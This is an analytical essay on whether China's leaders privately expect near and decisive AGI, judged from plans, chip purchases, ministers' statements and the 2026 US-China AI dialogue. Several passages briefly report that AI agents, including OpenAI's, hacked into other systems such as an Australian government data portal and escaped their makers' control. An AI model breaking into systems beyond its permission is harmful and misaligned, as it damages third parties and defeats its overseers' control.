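Anger about containment and worry about AGI are separate, though the unworried reading links them. An official can be sincerely angry about containment without thinking about AGI, because chip controls also hurt hospitals and car makers, or can exaggerate that anger while seriously worrying about AGI. So even if everyone agreed on whether Chinese complaints about American motives were sincere, the complaints wouldn't show whether officials worry about AGI.

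Chinese leaders may worry that AI will cause accidents and help hackers, that AGI is only a few years off, or that whoever gets it first will hold a decisive advantage. By late 2026 Chinese officials were openly expressing the first worry. The dispute is about the other two, and leaders' actions may be better evidence of those than their public statements.

### What leaders would do under each reading

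Leaders who thought AGI was decades away, or would matter about as much as electricity did, would spend on spreading AI through the economy and let companies publish their best models. They would treat chips as an industry to build, and could accept a few years of weaker computers to end their dependence on America. They would also discuss AI with Washington through the officials who already handled trade, and would bargain over it as they did over tariffs and soya beans.

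Leaders who thought AGI was near and decisive would believe they had only a few years, so a delay in getting computing power would alarm them. They would buy every good chip they could and concentrate the chips in one or two laboratories. They would limit what researchers published and where they travelled, and try to slow the Americans by treaty or sabotage. They would hide much of this, but power stations, chip shipments and missing scientists are hard to hide completely.

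If China's leaders had recently changed their minds, the record should show new budgets, new officials in charge and new wording in accounts of Xi's meetings, all from around the same date. The obvious period to check is 2026, when American companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into other people's systems.

### AGI in the plans and the budgets

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave the most direct support for the view that Beijing is unworried when he testified in April 2026 at a House committee hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) states flatly that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and instead want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services. He was contradicting a view popular at the hearing, which is a small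 reason to trust him.

Chan describes three contests that matter more to China than the one for AGI. To compete on efficiency, Chinese companies build models that run on fewer chips, because they use only part of the network for each word and store numbers less precisely. To compete on adoption, they give models away and sell cloud services in emerging markets. In the physical world, they put AI into cars, drones and robots, where China's factories give it an advantage. The AI Plus policy, which the State Council set out in August 2025, fits this description. Its targets are for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so they do not show whether China is getting closer to AGI.

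The strongest documentary evidence against Chan is the five-year plan Beijing adopted a month before he testified. The plan includes a clause on exploring paths towards 通用人工智能 (AGI), which probably refers to more than a good chatbot. Chan's "not" is therefore too strong, since Chinese planners say AGI is at least one of the things they want to explore.

But planners choose their verbs carefully, and "explore" is a weak one. The same planners called for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors. An official reading both passages would see that overcoming the controls mattered more, which supports Chan's view of priorities even though the clause counts against his wording. A planner who wanted to hide an AGI programme would also choose a weak verb, but would more likely have left the clause out.

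Chan himself gives a better argument against drawing conclusions about what Beijing believes. He attributes China's focus partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints, because Chinese companies can't get enough advanced chips or capital. He told the committee that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, America would hold "the decisive advantage". A government at that disadvantage has good reason to say that the real contest is about factories and robots, whether or not it believes this. What China does under these constraints is only indirect evidence of what it would choose without them.

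State spending may also show what Beijing believes. Chan says China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips. Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of that market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000. Chinese chipmakers, which now produce about 20,000 advanced wafers a year, hoped to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

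A government would want all of this whether or not it was racing for AGI. According to Chan, two sets of American actions sped up the chip programme. In Trump's first term, Washington cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese company that made its chips and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration then imposed export controls in 2022 and 2023. The earlier measures preceded ChatGPT, so the programme began for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

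How China allocates its chips is better evidence of what Beijing believes than how many it makes. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, but a government that believed in a sprint to AGI could still send most of them to a single laboratory. Instead, ByteDance and Alibaba, which are competitors, were both planning to order them. Spreading scarce chips among rivals makes more sense for a government that wants AI used everywhere than for one that expects a decisive breakthrough soon.

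The money is also spread thinly. Beijing's new national venture fund has a target of $138 billion, and one of its priorities is "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Much of the money is supposed to come from local governments and private investors over many years. By Chan's figures, four American companies planned to spend nearly five times the fund's target in 2026 alone. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A secret state budget could close some of this gap, but one of the necessary size would be hard to hide.

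Two further facts favour the worried reading. The Beijing city government was using the term 通用人工智能 in May 2023, when it issued measures to promote the technology, years before the national plan. And in early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, as a government does with people who know valuable secrets. But the officials also reportedly feared that the Americans might arrest an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request in 2018. A government could have that fear about any important industry.

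### The Nvidia chips that Beijing discouraged

On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over claims that the chip contained a "backdoor" that could be used to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing was barring foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money.

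Trump's offer of the far stronger H200 in December 2025 was a harder test. According to Reuters, Chinese customs officers were told in January 2026 that the chip was not permitted, and officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Beijing let several large companies import a first batch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was still describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 in November 2026. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

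Beijing has turned down the best chips it could legally buy in order to help Huawei catch up in the 2030s. Of all its actions, this best fits the view that its leaders are not worried about AGI. If they expected AGI to decide the century's balance of power by 2028, they would probably have bought the chips.

This inference has weaknesses, though. Bessent's government had been criticised at home for allowing the sales, so he had a reason to make them sound small. Chinese companies may also have held back because Washington wanted a share of the revenue. And a government that feared a decisive contest might be especially unwilling to depend on chips that its rival could stop supplying, or perhaps disable, partway through.

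Chinese companies also had other sources of computing power. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If a company can rent better chips in another country, refusing the H200 is a smaller sacrifice than it seems.

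On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which threatened the supply of rented chips. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen three days later. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony, when it could easily have retaliated by letting the pause lapse.

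This restraint is what one would expect if Beijing saw the rules as one more trade irritant. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was showing "some patience" and had many options. But leaders desperate for computing power might have behaved the same way. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Xi saw Trump as his best hope of stopping a spiral of further controls. On that view, Xi kept the minerals flowing because he badly wanted the chips. He also had domestic reasons for calm, with a Party congress coming in 2027.

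### The security minister's warning

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his list of AI risks in September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the internet regulator. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, he also wanted China to work faster on managing them.

Chen's article sounds more worried than any other statement by a senior Chinese official, and its tone is new. Some years earlier Yin Hejun, the science minister, had written in the same magazine that AI was the "largest variable" in reshaping national competitiveness and a new focus of great-power competition. Yin warned against smothering innovation with bad governance and hardly mentioned the dangers of the most advanced systems. Two ministers with different jobs would write differently anyway, but Chen also had particular new models to be alarmed about, which Yin did not.

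Even so, Chen was asking for faster work on something the Party had promised two years earlier. Its 2024 resolution on reform, which Xi helped to draft, had proposed an oversight system for AI security, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note. Chen also runs the ministry that hunts spies and subversion, and its budget and standing grow when readers think that foreign technology threatens the state.

The article is some evidence against the idea that China's leaders conceal their concern, because the minister best placed to keep a secret voiced his concern in a magazine. It fits better with the idea that they recently changed their minds, but only about how dangerous AI is. The minister could fear American hacking tools that already exist without expecting AGI soon, and nothing reported from the article suggests that he expected it.

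### Three summits and a dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed to restart government talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva in 2024. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier summits, along with trade and investment bodies and a tariff deal.

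The two countries' trade negotiators worked out the talks when they met in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. China's Commerce Ministry said afterwards that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would lead an AI dialogue inside the existing trade talks. They had held a first exchange about risks and benefits, would hold another by the end of November, and had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The ministry listed this seventh among ten results, after coal, farm goods and financial services.

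This evidence partly supports both readings. A government that thought AGI might decide its survival would be unlikely to leave the subject to the people negotiating coal tariffs. On the other hand, He is a vice-premier and Politburo member, while a Foreign Ministry department head led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. The higher rank could mean that Beijing now takes AI more seriously. The simpler explanation is that He and Bessent already had a working relationship, when few other senior Chinese and American officials did.

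The White House's account called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry still called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. Asked about the difference, a spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

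The remark shows how politely Beijing wanted to handle Trump that week, but nothing about what it expects from the technology, including whether it thinks superintelligence is coming. The spokesperson introduced the remark as a matter of "terminology for artificial intelligence", and so treated the American phrase as another name for AI. Chinese officials went on saying "AI" afterwards.

Two days later a reporter asked whether a bilateral dialogue, which seemed closer to the American model, meant that China had changed its position on global governance. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should remain the main channel. He described the talks with Washington as part of a relationship of "strategic stability", the slogan Beijing used that year for its whole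 relationship with the United States. This is what the unworried reading predicts, since on that reading AI talks serve diplomacy in general.

玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, came closer to the substance in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the November round might discuss. The article cites a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that specific questions would wait until November. The negotiators would need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would also need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what should happen to a government that failed to report.

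Here a semi-official Chinese writer discusses models that escape their makers' control as a practical matter for diplomats, which is good evidence that people near the talks take the danger seriously. They could do so without believing in AGI, because existing systems had just escaped their makers' control. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

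On 23 October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told two American visitors that China and the United States should keep AI under human control and discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

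Xi's phrase about human control appears in his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and his officials had been using it for three years. It could look like a change of mind because the official account of his Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 stressed self-reliance and applications. The new element was that he raised human control with an American president as a subject for joint work, and he had done something similar with Biden over nuclear weapons in 2024.

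AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Xi agreed to that, he went well beyond the nuclear promise. But neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar notes that neither has explained how it would work. An American cabinet member's summary of a private conversation is poor evidence of what Xi believes. VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. That goal will make it hard to keep people involved in every decision.

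The second round of the dialogue was due after the summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the date as 27 November and that preparations were under way in person and online. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In a Caixin commentary published three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri, a law professor in Shenzhen, proposed that they go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These advance reports show that Beijing was willing to set a date, but they can't show that the officials met or agreed on anything, so the November round isn't yet evidence for either reading.

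By the start of December the two governments were arguing again. Washington had warned companies that they might lose their assets under new Chinese rules if they complied with American export controls, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi were still due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time in a year.

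According to Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi raised Taiwan, trade, fraud and drugs, and referred indirectly to the chip rules. The accounts do not report him asking for American companies to slow down or limit the training of more powerful models, and that apparent omission may reveal more about Beijing's beliefs than the dialogue does. If Xi thought an American company was a year or two from a system that could subdue China, slowing that company would be the most important thing he could ask of Trump. He may have asked in private. But Beijing could easily have supported a slowdown in public after Amodei's call in September, and its officials instead complained about fear-mongering. Beijing had good reason to reject Amodei's terms, but a frightened government would probably have made a counter-offer.

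### Why one act can fit both readings

Most of Beijing's decisions do not show what its leaders believe, because leaders with different beliefs would have made the same decisions.

Chinese leaders would want the incident channel whether they think AGI is near or far off, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about their view of AGI from their agreement to it. Leaders who think AGI is far off would still want the channel because an American AI agent that got into a Chinese power company's network could start a crisis tomorrow. They would also please Trump without giving anything up. Leaders who think AGI is near would want it even more, since they would expect worse incidents soon.

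Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders privately regard AGI as near and decisive. If leaders who hold this view would agree to a dialogue nine times in ten, and leaders who don't, eight times in ten, China's agreement should raise the estimate only to 22 per cent. Turning down good American chips is more informative. If leaders who hold the view would do this three times in ten, and leaders who don't, seven times in ten, the estimate should fall from 20 per cent to about 10.

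Secrecy weakens the evidence further. Suppose unworried leaders would almost never create a single national AGI laboratory, while worried ones would create one and fail to hide it four times in ten. Discovering such a laboratory would raise the estimated probability that leaders are worried from 20 per cent to above 80. Finding nothing would lower it only to about 13, because worried leaders would often have kept the laboratory hidden. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's observation that there is no sign of a Manhattan-type project is therefore useful but can't settle the question. Analysts will also choose different numbers, so they can read the same news honestly and still disagree widely.

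Treating Beijing as a single actor is also misleading. Huawei benefits when officials discourage Nvidia purchases, ByteDance loses, and the Cyberspace Administration gains authority either way. A decision that looks like a judgement about AGI may result from a dispute between ministries about something else. Xi's personal view could also differ from what his colleagues write in plans, and his would matter most in a crisis.

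### Observations that would separate them

| Observation | Why it would help | State of the record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The centre orders most of the best chips into one laboratory | Unworried leaders would have no reason to starve China's other companies | Rival companies buy chips separately |
| Leading researchers stop publishing | Secrecy is costly, so leaders would impose it only for something important | Chinese companies still publish papers and open models |
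| Beijing asks Washington to limit the training of new models | Unworried leaders would gain little from it | Requests reported in public concern chips, Taiwan and incident reports |
| Censors consistently block American AGI forecasts | Suggests that leaders consider the subject sensitive in itself | Calvin Duff found none of the four essays he studied blocked |
| A leader's internal speech treats AGI as decisive | Leaders have less reason to pose for their own officials | The official accounts of Xi's remarks do not |

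In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An analyst could apply the same test to Chinese AI companies today, and so far they are still publishing. Chan reports that they release detailed technical reports with their models, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in them. If DeepSeek and Alibaba suddenly stopped releasing their best models, that would deserve much more attention than another editorial, though a company might also close its models simply to earn more from them.

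A centrally directed programme would be strong evidence that leaders took AGI seriously, but not necessarily that they thought it decisive. Some of Benjamin Todd's Chinese contacts expected Beijing to copy a prominent American project, and governments sometimes copy to avoid looking backward. Alarm would explain the programme better than imitation if Beijing made large sacrifices for it, such as taking chips away from profitable companies or buying every H200 on offer after two years of discouraging such purchases.

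Censorship is the weakest of these tests, because Chinese editors already cut passages that portray the Party as a thief or a tyranny, and many American forecasts contain such passages. Censors who blocked one of these forecasts might be protecting the Party's image. An analyst could infer something about Beijing's view of AGI only if censors blocked technical forecasts that never mention China.

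Internal documents would be the best evidence, especially instructions that provincial officials or company bosses have to carry out, because a leader who misleads his subordinates gets the wrong policy. Such documents rarely leak, and foreign demand for them gives forgers a motive. But the Party sometimes publishes Xi's speeches long after he gives them, as it did with his remarks on Western decline. If *Qiushi* one day printed a speech from 2025 or 2026 in which he told officials how close he thought AGI was, analysts would have a statement of his view that was not originally addressed to them. They would still have to ask why the editors printed it then.
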